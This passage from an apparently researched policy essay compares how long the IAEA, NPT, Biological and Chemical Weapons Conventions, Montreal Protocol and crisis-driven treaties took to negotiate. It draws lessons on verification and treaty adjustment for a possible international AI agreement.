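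Safeguards were the next obstacle. On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that left Article III, on inspection, blank. West Germany and four other states without nuclear weapons belonged, along with France, to Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which had its own inspectors. The five did not want the IAEA to replace those inspectors, but the Soviet Union objected to Western Europeans inspecting themselves. The compromise of January 1968 let states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". States had up to 180 days after the treaty's entry into force to start negotiating those agreements, and eighteen months after that to bring them into force. As in 1956, the negotiators had agreed on inspections but put off deciding how to carry them out.

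How long the Non-Proliferation Treaty took depends more than usual on the starting date. It was signed nearly ten years after Aiken's first proposal and six years and seven months after the 1961 resolution, but only 34 months after the first American draft, the same time the IAEA took.

### What the other states obtained

The superpowers could write a treaty between themselves, but it would be useless unless states without nuclear weapons signed it. This gave those states some bargaining power, which they used mainly in the last year of negotiations. The August 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and set no end date for the treaty.

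The final treaty gave them three things. Article IV confirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information, wording Mexico had pressed for. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The treaty would run for 25 years, after which the parties would decide by majority whether to extend it. Italy and West Germany in particular had resisted a permanent commitment.

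The superpowers gave up little in return for the signatures. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, though several non-aligned states had wanted the deal to include actual steps toward it. India refused to sign the treaty, which it considered discriminatory. The 25-year term fits the finding of Bearce and colleagues that agreements with an end date are quicker to reach, although one case can't show that the term saved time. The term also reduced the treaty's durability less than the theory would suggest, because the parties made it permanent in 1995.

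France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, stayed out of the treaty. The others were able to go ahead without them because its main purpose was to stop new countries from getting the bomb.

### What three years bought

Fischer's *Looking back* concludes that when the IAEA opened in 1957, none of the four tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it was likely to be achieved soon. Fischer, a historian, worked for the agency from its beginning. The bank for fissile material never came into being. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, Britain 20 and the Soviet Union 50, while the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. A glut of uranium had left the agency with no scarce supply to distribute, and the UN had already organised the conference at which scientists disclosed most of the secrets of nuclear technology. The agency could not begin inspections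 because it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard".

Part of the reason was that governments could bypass the IAEA. Bechhoefer and Stein had warned that if a supplier offered better terms directly, countries would have little reason to go to the agency. Many members of the US Congress preferred direct deals, which let them choose the recipients, and by the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

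People who propose an IAEA for AI usually have today's agency in mind. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes a body that inspects facilities, checks that states are not secretly building others and reports violations to the UN Security Council. It draws sensible lessons, including that an AI agreement would need strong verification. But most of the agency's authority to do this comes from the NPT and from agreements that followed it. It would therefore be a mistake to use the time taken to negotiate the IAEA's 1956 statute to estimate how long it would take to create an AI agency with the present IAEA's powers.

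An AI agency with only the powers of the 1956 Statute would have a budget, a board and a staff. It could check how members used computing power or models that it had supplied, or that a government had asked it to watch. It could not enter an American or Chinese company's data centre to inspect a training run, and no member would have promised to limit its training runs. The American and Chinese governments could probably found such a body in three years, perhaps faster if they already agreed on who would run it.

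The IAEA gave Soviet and American officials a place to work together, and Fischer thinks that habit survived later crises and kept Cold War quarrels out of the agency's meetings after 1963. It also gave the NPT's negotiators an existing inspectorate to assign the work to. But the NPT was not signed until 1968, more than fourteen years after Eisenhower's speech, and the states that signed that year had still not agreed how the inspections would work. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) points out that the agency's Statute came more than ten years after governments first took up the idea of control.

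Building an agency around a scarce resource is also risky. Eisenhower's plan relied on countries needing uranium that only the agency or a few governments could provide, but the shortage ended before the agency opened. Advanced chips are scarce now, and some proposals would offer access to them as the reward for joining. If an AI agency took three years to found, its designers would have to guess how scarce chips would be when it opened.

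## Speed against strength: the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions

The IAEA's founders and the NPT's drafters saved time by leaving the details of inspection for later. The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) went further and left inspection out. States signed it in April 1972, three years and eight months after Britain proposed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opens military sites and private factories to international inspectors. States signed it in January 1993, more than 24 years after the Geneva committee that also negotiated the BWC put chemical weapons on its agenda.

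The two conventions are unusually easy to compare because each bans a whole class of weapon, and diplomats treated the two weapons as a single problem until the late 1960s. The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer to negotiate partly because it is stronger, but its strength accounts for far less than the full 24 years. Armies also wanted chemical weapons more than biological ones, and the Cold War held up the chemical talks for reasons that had little to do with drafting.

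### Why Britain wanted to separate them

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their manufacture or storage. About 40 states joined it with reservations, many of which let them retaliate in kind, so in practice it was a promise not to strike first. Governments discussed a total ban at the League of Nations in the 1930s and at the UN after 1945 without result, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote around the end of 1989.

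In the summer of 1968 the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which had just finished work on the NPT, returned to chemical and biological weapons. That August Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says helped to end the impasse. In July 1969 Britain submitted a complete draft, which a minister told Parliament would ban the use, production and possession of biological weapons (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*).

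The Soviet Union, its allies and many non-aligned countries wanted one treaty for both kinds of weapon. Many governments feared that a chemical ban would never follow if the committee first settled the easier question of biological weapons. The United States was undecided. Its delegate told the committee in July 1969 that "we are not clear in our own minds" about a separate treaty, according to CBW Events, which compiles chronologies of policy on these weapons.

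By then the Nixon administration was reviewing its own policy, and the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had made the subject controversial. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally and announced that the United States would destroy its stocks whether or not other countries did the same. On chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating agents.

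The difference between the two conventions followed military opinion of the weapons. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, explains that biological weapons were unpredictable and of limited value in combat, so a state that cheated would gain little and negotiators thought they could do without checks. Chemical weapons worked immediately and predictably, and governments would not ban them without intrusive inspection. UNIDIR is sceptical of this official reasoning, because armed forces that valued chemical weapons were reluctant to give them up anyway. Western governments may have found it convenient to demand inspections the Soviet Union was sure to refuse.

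### A text in six months

In March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a biological treaty as a first step. Goldblat thinks Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons sixteen months earlier made this easier. The Soviet delegation then tabled its own draft. That November a British minister told Parliament that the final text came directly from the Soviet draft and covered much the same ground as Britain's (Hansard, 1971). But the final text left out Britain's explicit ban on use and its requirement that the UN Secretary-General automatically investigate any complaint of a biological attack.

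On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts. Five days later, according to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*, the British ambassador, Henry Hainworth, called them "a less ambitious objective". He pointed out that states that had reserved a right to retaliate under the Geneva Protocol would keep it. Britain still joined eleven other countries in submitting the final version on 28 September, six months after the Soviet concession. The General Assembly approved it in December by 110 votes to none.

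The BWC was quick to write partly because it is so short. Its fifteen articles come to barely half the length of the one article that sets up the CWC's organisation (Tuzmukhamedov, 2021). The BWC bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it does not define those quantities. Members need not declare what they hold or prove that they have destroyed anything. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation.

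France refused to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. Its representative told the UN that the treaty was a step towards "disarmament without control" and an extremely dangerous precedent. He added that relying on each state's own means of observation was unfair to states with few such means. France banned biological weapons under domestic law in 1972 but did not join the convention until 1984.

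### The price of having no inspectors

In April and May 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In March 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of running a secret weapons programme and said that spores had probably escaped from one of its laboratories. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention offered no way to settle the question, and it stayed open until 1992, when Russian officials admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The Soviet Union had been one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents, and it had declared that it possessed no biological weapons.

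The lack of inspectors also made it hard for a government to clear itself of an accusation. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of involvement in attacks with fungal toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, citing witnesses who had seen aircraft spray a yellow material. Some scientists later found that the material was mostly wild honeybee droppings, and several laboratories could not confirm the first positive tests. Goldblat considers it a serious defect that a suspected state had no impartial body to turn to.

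After the Cold War, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add the verification measures that its negotiators had left out in 1971. A group of government experts, VEREX, studied possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and a special conference in September 1994 agreed on a mandate for negotiations to strengthen the convention (Dando and Whitby 2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). Talks on a verification protocol began in January 1995. They ended after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence work and trade secrets at risk. The failed effort to add inspections had lasted about nine years, whereas the convention itself had taken less than four years to negotiate.

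Part of the difficulty was that a ban on biological weapons is hard to verify. The IAEA checks nuclear plants largely by accounting for their material, but Goldblat notes that this is not feasible for biological agents. A few people can make dangerous quantities quickly, in buildings that are hard to identify, and defensive research can look the same as offensive research. The negotiators of the 1990s probably also felt less pressure to finish because the ban was already in force.

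The next serious attempt began in 2022, when members set up a working group whose mandate, according to the United Nations (2026), includes "possible legally-binding measures". The group decides by consensus and is due to report to a conference in 2027. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

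That percentage makes the group look closer to success than it is, because no government has to keep to its agreement on a paragraph if the whole report fails. The chair had also set aside some of the hardest subjects during the session, including the role of consensus in any new bodies the report creates. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions and that the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding". Even if delegates adopt the report, its part on verification mostly lists what later discussions might cover. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he remained optimistic, but that without agreement the process might implode and leave members where they were in 2021.

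### Sixteen years of argument over inspection

In Article IX of the BWC, members promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a chemical treaty modelled on the BWC. It would have banned the weapons and required states to destroy their stocks, but with almost no international verification, which most Western governments found unacceptable. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a newspaper report from 19 April 1972, nine days after the BWC opened for signature, that Britain had joined the United States in opposing a Soviet proposal to ban chemical arms.

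In 1974 Japan proposed a compromise in which the treaty would exempt some chemicals at first, and members would extend the ban as verification methods improved. The Americans and Soviets held their own talks from 1976 to 1980 and agreed that the ban should be comprehensive from the start, which seems to have ended interest in the gradual approach. They did not agree on compulsory on-site inspection, and the talks stopped as relations between the two governments worsened.

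The forum in Geneva was slow as well. It met for about six months a year and decided everything by consensus. It did not set up a working group on chemical weapons until March 1980. *Genesis and Historical Development*, an account by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), says the group's task was at first to "define" the issues. In 1984 its members received a mandate to negotiate the whole convention "except for its final drafting". Most delegations wanted to delete that exception, but the United States was still refusing in 1989.

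In April 1984 Vice-President Bush presented an American draft that let any party demand an inspection of another's government sites on 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. These became known as challenge inspections. The Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. It had grounds to call the draft one-sided, because the government owned most of the chemical industry in a socialist country, while private American firms could turn inspectors away under the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The United States amended the draft in 1986 to include private companies that supplied a government.

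The American draft still became the basis for what delegates called the rolling text. Each year they updated this joint draft, putting disputed wording in brackets and objections in footnotes. UNIDIR thinks the rolling text helped lock in what they had already agreed.

The Soviet position on inspection changed in steps. In 1982 Soviet officials accepted regular inspections of stockpile destruction, and in early 1984 they agreed to have inspectors continuously present at some destruction sites. In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev offered to declare Soviet stocks within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal, and in October diplomats from the Geneva talks visited a Soviet chemical weapons base.

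### The clauses that took five more years

Even after that, delegates needed more than five years to reach signature, partly because they had to settle the order in which states would destroy their weapons. Neither superpower wanted to run out first, and they did not immediately agree on how to compare their different stockpiles. By 1989 they had agreed to destroy the weapons over ten years, with the two stockpiles equal by the eighth year. They had also agreed in principle to use a formula to set the amounts and types to be destroyed.

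Some governments also wanted to keep a reserve. In 1987 France proposed that each state could keep producing a limited "security stockpile" during the ten years, but withdrew the idea when almost every other delegation objected. In 1989 the American administration considered asking for a similar right. It was behind schedule in producing binary weapons, which mix two less poisonous chemicals on the way to the target, and feared that the treaty would stop production too soon. President Bush also wanted to keep 2% of American stocks until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined.

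In September 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum to exchange data on their chemical weapons stocks and later check the figures on site, without waiting for the CWC. In June 1990 they agreed to destroy much of their stocks and to settle the inspection procedures by the end of that year, but they missed the deadline. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, opposed the CWC, but its paper *The Chemical Weapons Convention* attributes the delay partly to turmoil in the Soviet Union and partly to progress in Geneva, which made a separate deal less necessary. Even so, the two governments had already agreed on destruction and could not write the rules for checking it in seven months.

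After 1987, the negotiations focused mainly on civilian industry. Some chemicals that go into nerve agents also have ordinary commercial uses. The Soviet bloc had proposed banning commercial production of one family of compounds used in nerve agents, but Western governments rejected the ban as too much interference in legitimate business. Negotiators instead built on a 1985 Swedish proposal that sorted chemicals into three categories by risk. Factories handling the riskiest chemicals would face the tightest production limits and the most inspection, while others would mainly report data.

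The negotiators then tested the rules in real factories. The United States held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant in February 1989, and the Soviet Union and many other countries ran their own. Delegates reviewed the results in Geneva and drew up an annex to protect the business secrets that inspectors might see. In September 1989 governments met representatives of the chemical industry at a conference in Canberra. Nobody knows how much time the trials saved, but they let negotiators find faults in the procedures before they became law. They also gave companies a part in the talks while the text could still change. Governments could run similar trial inspections at data centres before any AI treaty talks begin.

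The clause on challenge inspections was the hardest to finish. A government that wanted to inspect a rival's secret sites had to open its own. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that delegates had originally seen these inspections as dramatic measures of last resort, and that their scope was particularly difficult to negotiate. In January 1991, Canada and the Netherlands reported on a joint trial of a challenge inspection. Six months later, the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan put forward a shared proposal.

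By then President Bush had made the largest American concessions. On 13 May 1991 he announced that the United States would destroy all its chemical weapons and give up their use, even in retaliation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* called this unrealistic and cited Soviet cheating on the BWC as a warning.

Two complete drafts helped to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention. Australia presented the first in March 1992, offering compromises on the open questions. On 22 June the negotiating committee's German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, issued the second, which combined the wording delegates had agreed with his own compromises on the rest. Governments then had to accept or reject a package instead of arguing over each disputed passage. The United States accepted it a month later, von Wagner made final changes in August, and 130 countries signed the convention in Paris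 the following January.

### How much of the difference was the price of strength

The gap between the two treaties depends on when the count starts:

| Time to signature, counted from | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Subject taken up in Geneva | 3 years 8 months (August 1968) | 24 years 5 months (August 1968) |
| Draft that became the basis of the treaty | about 1 year (March 1971) | 8 years 9 months (April 1984) |
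| Soviet acceptance of the treaty's basic approach | about 1 year (March 1971) | 5 years 5 months (August 1987) |

The last row is the closest measure of how much longer a strong treaty takes. Once the main rivals had agreed on what kind of treaty they wanted, the strong one took about four and a half years longer than the weak one. This estimate is rough. Delegates had written part of the CWC before August 1987, so its detail added more time than the estimate shows. But the conference sat for only half of each year, so the CWC's five and a half years included less than three years of formal sessions. A forum that worked all year might have finished considerably sooner. Previous experience also helped, as the American–Soviet procedures for challenge inspection drew on the 1987 treaty that eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range missiles.

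The rivals took the other nineteen years or so to agree to inspection at all. The Soviet draft of 1972 was as undemanding as the BWC, yet Western governments never accepted it. They would trust the Soviet Union to give up germ weapons, which they thought nearly useless, but not nerve gas. This fits the CNAS finding that states mostly ban weapons that are not especially effective. It also means that the BWC was both quick and weak because biological weapons had little military value. Giving up inspections would not have been enough to get a quick chemical treaty.

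The end of the Cold War matters as much. The Soviet concessions on chemical inspection came as East–West relations improved, and different drafting would not have produced them in 1975. Iraq had used gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Bush's concessions came ten weeks after the American-led war against Iraq ended in 1991. The war may have sped up the last stage of the negotiations, but the rolling text was already far advanced, so the war can't explain much of the process as a whole.

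### Whether the quick treaty got in the way

France's fear of a bad precedent was only partly justified. The BWC did not noticeably delay the chemical treaty. The Soviet Union used it as a model in 1972, but Soviet resistance to inspection would have blocked a strong chemical ban anyway. The BWC may have helped a little, because its review conferences gave members a regular occasion to ask about progress on the promise in Article IX.

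The objection is stronger for biological weapons. If Britain had kept biological and chemical weapons in the same negotiation, a joint treaty in 1993 might have covered both with one inspectorate. Instead, governments that wanted biological inspections in the 1990s had to negotiate them separately with states that already benefited from the ban. This argument assumes that joint negotiators would have solved the problems that defeated the protocol. They might just as easily have written a strong chemical part and a weak biological one, or taken longer over both.

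The BWC didn't disarm either superpower, since the United States had renounced its biological weapons before the treaty existed and the Soviet Union kept a secret programme. Any benefit must have come mainly from its effect on other countries, more than 100 of which had joined by the end of 1988. CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons. That is plausible but hard to test, because few armies wanted them. The treaty did make the Soviet programme illegal. When Russia admitted to the programme in 1992, it also promised to open the secret military laboratories to international inspection.

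On balance, the British decision to separate biological from chemical weapons looks right. If the committee had kept them together, there would probably have been no ban on possessing either before the late 1980s, and the biological ban would have had to survive the breakdown of 1980 along with the chemical one. The BWC's weakness might have mattered less if its members had fixed a timetable for tightening it, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did fifteen years later.

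The tactic works only if governments will give something up without inspections. For AI, that might be its use in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, if military planners see little value in it there. They are much less likely to accept limits on frontier training this way, because governments and companies expect a great deal from the systems and a secret breach could bring a large advantage. Rivals would probably refuse a training cap without inspections, as the West refused the Soviet draft of 1972. If they did sign one, the Soviet record under the BWC suggests that at least one of them might go on training beyond the cap.

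## The Montreal Protocol: a modest first treaty, tightened later

The members of the BWC never managed to strengthen it. The Montreal Protocol was also modest when governments signed it in 1987, but less than three years later they agreed to replace its 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying gases with a complete phase-out. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) counts nine months from the start of formal talks to signature, far less than any of the weapons treaties took. That count is correct, but it leaves out most of the work that went into the treaty.

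The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift up to that height, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the solvents that cleaned computer chips, because they were cheap and neither poisonous nor flammable. Government experts began work on a treaty in 1982, according to *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the UN's part in the matter. The time the treaty took depends on which of these events starts the clock:

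| Counted from | To signature (16 September 1987) | To agreement on a full phase-out (June 1990) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific warning, 1974 | 13 years | 16 years |
| First UN talks, 1982 | under 6 years | about 8 years |
| First session on the protocol, December 1986 | 9½ months | 3½ years |

### What the slow years produced

The talks that began in 1982 led to the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985. This was a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and creates a place to meet but leaves specific limits to later agreements called protocols. A proposal to control CFCs had been under discussion since 1983, but governments could not agree on controls. The convention covered only research, cooperation and monitoring, which disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

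Two months later, the governing body of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) authorised a conference to adopt a protocol. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay based on the chief American negotiator's book, the decision set a target of 1987 and called for a workshop first, on topics including the costs and effects of possible controls. European industry opposed it.

In 1984 American agencies, UN bodies, the European Commission and the German research ministry also started a joint study by about 150 scientists, which filled nearly 1,100 pages. The negotiator, Benedick, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that an accepted body of data was a precondition for a deal. The data did not prove the danger. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the computer models sometimes gave conflicting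 results. But by 1986 governments had a shared account of what scientists did and did not know.

Smith (2010), a retired American diplomat, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal that Benedick used a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls.

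The first session on the protocol opened in Geneva that December. According to the American delegation's report in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986), 25 governments came, fewer than half as many as UNEP had expected. Speakers from every regional bloc agreed that they needed new controls soon, so the remaining arguments were over which chemicals to control, how much and by when. The formal sessions up to signature took only about 21 days in total. Much of the bargaining took place between sessions, in a small group convened by UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, and in informal meetings in Brussels, Geneva and The Hague.

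The Vienna Convention probably sped up the later talks, because delegates no longer had to argue about whether or where to negotiate. But such preparation does not guarantee an effective protocol. Governments also began with a framework convention on climate change, in 1992, and followed it with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified Kyoto.

### A short text that members could change

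The United States first proposed cutting CFCs by 95%. In April 1987, under pressure from senior officials at home, it retreated to 50%, according to a chronology by the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Delegates at that month's session agreed only on a freeze and a 20% cut, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1987). Some members of the Reagan administration still wanted weaker controls, arguing in part that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, but Reagan personally decided in favour of strong ones.

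Under the treaty, set out in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), each party would hold its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. Three halons, related chemicals used to put out fires, faced only a freeze, from 1992. The parties could cancel the 50% cut by a two-thirds vote, if those in favour also accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

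The longest deadlock was over what to count. The European Community wanted to limit production, while the United States wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated this article for the United States, said in an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, that European companies exported about 40% of what they made. Under a production limit, they could have supplied their home market by cutting exports, leaving importing countries short. Reinstein and a European official worked out over dinner that the treaty would have to limit both production and consumption. Neither had instructions that allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

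Negotiators could accept a modest cut partly because the protocol made it easy to tighten. Expert panels would report before each review, the first in 1990 and the rest at least every four years after that. The parties could then change the limits on listed chemicals by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote of parties that also accounted for at least half of consumption. The consumption requirement prevented many small consumers from imposing cuts on the large ones. New limits took effect six months after notification, without legislative ratification, and bound even the parties that had voted against them. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it, as LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* notes.

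The protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage states from staying out. Within a year of its entry into force, members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from states that had not joined. They would later list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban those imports too. For goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as computer chips, they agreed only to study whether a ban was feasible. A state that obeyed the limits without joining could be exempt, which kept the rules consistent with world trade law. Reinstein said the restrictions were meant to show countries like South Korea that they could not profit by staying out, and that members never had to impose them.

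Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. More than two dozen of them took part in the Montreal conference but had little influence on the talks, and an Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on that the issue was a "rich man's problem". The treaty's promise of financial help was vague, which made the text quicker to agree but left the expensive question of funding for the next round.

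### London and Copenhagen

In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible. Within a week DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them. In London in June 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and added more chemicals to the treaty. Consumption was growing fast in developing countries, whose refusal to join would have undermined the ban. Industrial countries therefore created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, though they rejected compulsory licensing of the new technology. At Copenhagen in November 1992 the parties agreed to earlier end dates of 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons. They also set a gradual phase-out for HCFCs, the first substitutes, which destroy less ozone than CFCs. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight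 to over ninety.

New evidence helped bring about the tighter limits, but so did falling costs. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, argues that the 1987 limits made companies invest in substitutes, which made deeper cuts cheaper and therefore easier to agree. She compared the number of patents and scientific articles mentioning 14 possible CFC substitutes with the number on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Relative to that group, patents rose about 400% after 1987 and articles about 500%. A second method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts more weight on the companies, whose choices about which chemicals to develop largely determined what diplomats thought possible. The two accounts are compatible, since the treaty created a market for substitutes and the companies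 chose which ones to develop.

The BWC had review conferences too, but no limits that its members could adjust and no market that grew as they tightened it.

### Four explanations for the speed

Governments called for controls on CFCs at Vienna two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole, the severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, in May 1985. The hole therefore cannot explain the decision to negotiate, though many people credit it. During the talks, most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that might have natural causes, and the proof that CFCs were to blame came after the treaty was signed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe it as a political trigger rather than a scientific one. It made the issue vivid to the public in 1986, which probably helped more in domestic politics than in the Geneva negotiations.

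Maxwell and Briscoe stress DuPont's interests. The company had about a quarter of the world's CFC capacity in the mid-1970s, but CFCs had become a low-profit product, and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would pay that only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American regulation, and American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the 1970s ban on most CFC spray cans in the United States. An international treaty would bind their European rivals too.

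The substitutes were not ready when the treaty was signed, although a common version of this explanation claims they were. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute, in 1980. But according to Falkner, DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and later stopped the work because there was no market. It revived the programme only in 1986. Dugoua found no burst of patents right after signature, which would have appeared if companies had been hiding finished inventions. Chemists knew which molecules were promising, but companies still had to learn to make them cheaply, test them for toxicity and redesign equipment. DuPont was therefore betting that it would beat its competitors in developing substitutes, when that competition had barely started.

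American leadership mattered because the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union at first opposed controls. Benedick says his delegation once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, sees the protocol as a way to impose on other countries a level of protection that Americans already had. It was also lucky that Belgium, which favoured controls, took over the European Community's presidency from Britain, the strongest opponent, in January 1987.

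The small number of producers may be the most important explanation. Fewer than six large companies stood to gain from the substitutes, and industrial countries used at least 80% of all CFCs. The United States and the European Community could settle most of the treaty between themselves, which fits Moser and Rose's finding that talks with fewer parties finish sooner. None of the four factors would have been enough alone. A small group of producers can block a treaty as easily as support one, and the European companies tried to block this one until late in the talks.

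### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Frontier AI also has few producers, mostly in the United States and China, but the technology is harder to contain because a trained model, unlike a chemical plant, can be copied, leaked or published.

The largest difference is that frontier AI has no substitute. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food or clean computer chips, which other chemicals could provide. People who buy frontier AI want the capability itself, which a treaty would limit. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international body to develop the most advanced AI, cites the switch from CFCs and says that its plan would not hinder most current AI development. That may be true for people who use AI for ordinary tasks, but it would not reassure companies whose investors expect each model to be much more capable than the last. A company might still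 support limits if it expected strict rules at home and wanted its foreign rivals to face them too, or if it could meet a safety standard that others couldn't. Maxwell and Briscoe call an alliance between such companies and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

The effect that Dugoua describes could weaken an AI treaty. The CFC limits strengthened the Montreal Protocol by leading companies to find ways of doing without CFCs, but a cap on training computation would reward more efficient training methods, which would make the cap less effective. MIRI's draft therefore has to restrict research as well, a much more intrusive rule than anything in the Montreal Protocol.

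*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus among the conditions for Montreal's success, and notes that AI moves faster and involves more diverse actors and more intense competition. The consensus in 1987 was weaker than this implies, because governments acted on a theory that measurements had not yet confirmed. But they had a shared assessment and models that predicted roughly how much damage a given quantity of CFCs would do. No comparable method exists for predicting the harm from a given amount of AI training, so AI negotiators would find it harder to justify any particular numerical limit.

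The adjustment procedure is the part most worth copying, because AI thresholds would go out of date quickly. Under MIRI's draft, the American or the Chinese government alone could keep an obsolete limit in place. The problem with using Montreal's voting rules instead, with votes weighted by computing power, is that China could be outvoted but nothing could pass without the United States, which probably has more than half of the world's AI computing power.

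Trade measures could work too, with advanced chips in place of CFCs, for as long as members control the supply. AI services that cross borders over the internet would be harder to stop than refrigerators at a port. Goods that a company outside the treaty designed with a forbidden model would pose the same problem that the 1987 negotiators put off for computer chips cleaned with CFCs. A ten-year delay for poorer countries would be riskier than it was for CFCs, because developers could move their training runs to an exempt country. Chip access or payments would be safer ways to persuade poorer countries to join.

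Counting from 1982 is more useful than the nine-month figure for estimating how long an AI treaty would take, because AI negotiators would also have to agree on the science and on a forum. By that count, the first binding limits took over five years and an agreed phase-out took about eight.

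## Treaties made quickly after a crisis

Two other shocks seem to have sped up diplomacy more than the ozone hole, which drew public attention to a negotiation that governments had already decided to hold. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Nine months later they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. After the reactor accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, governments took five months to adopt two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. Both cases suggest that a disaster could produce an AI treaty within a year, but in both, officials had done much of the work before the shock, and governments left out anything that needed inspectors.

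### The test-ban talks before Cuba

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll. The explosion was nearly twice as powerful as predicted, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout became a worldwide worry, and in May 1955 the Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history printed with the treaty text, verification was the most persistent obstacle from then on. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued in 1956 that a ban needed no controls because other countries would notice any secret test. President Eisenhower replied that this was true only for tests of the largest weapons.

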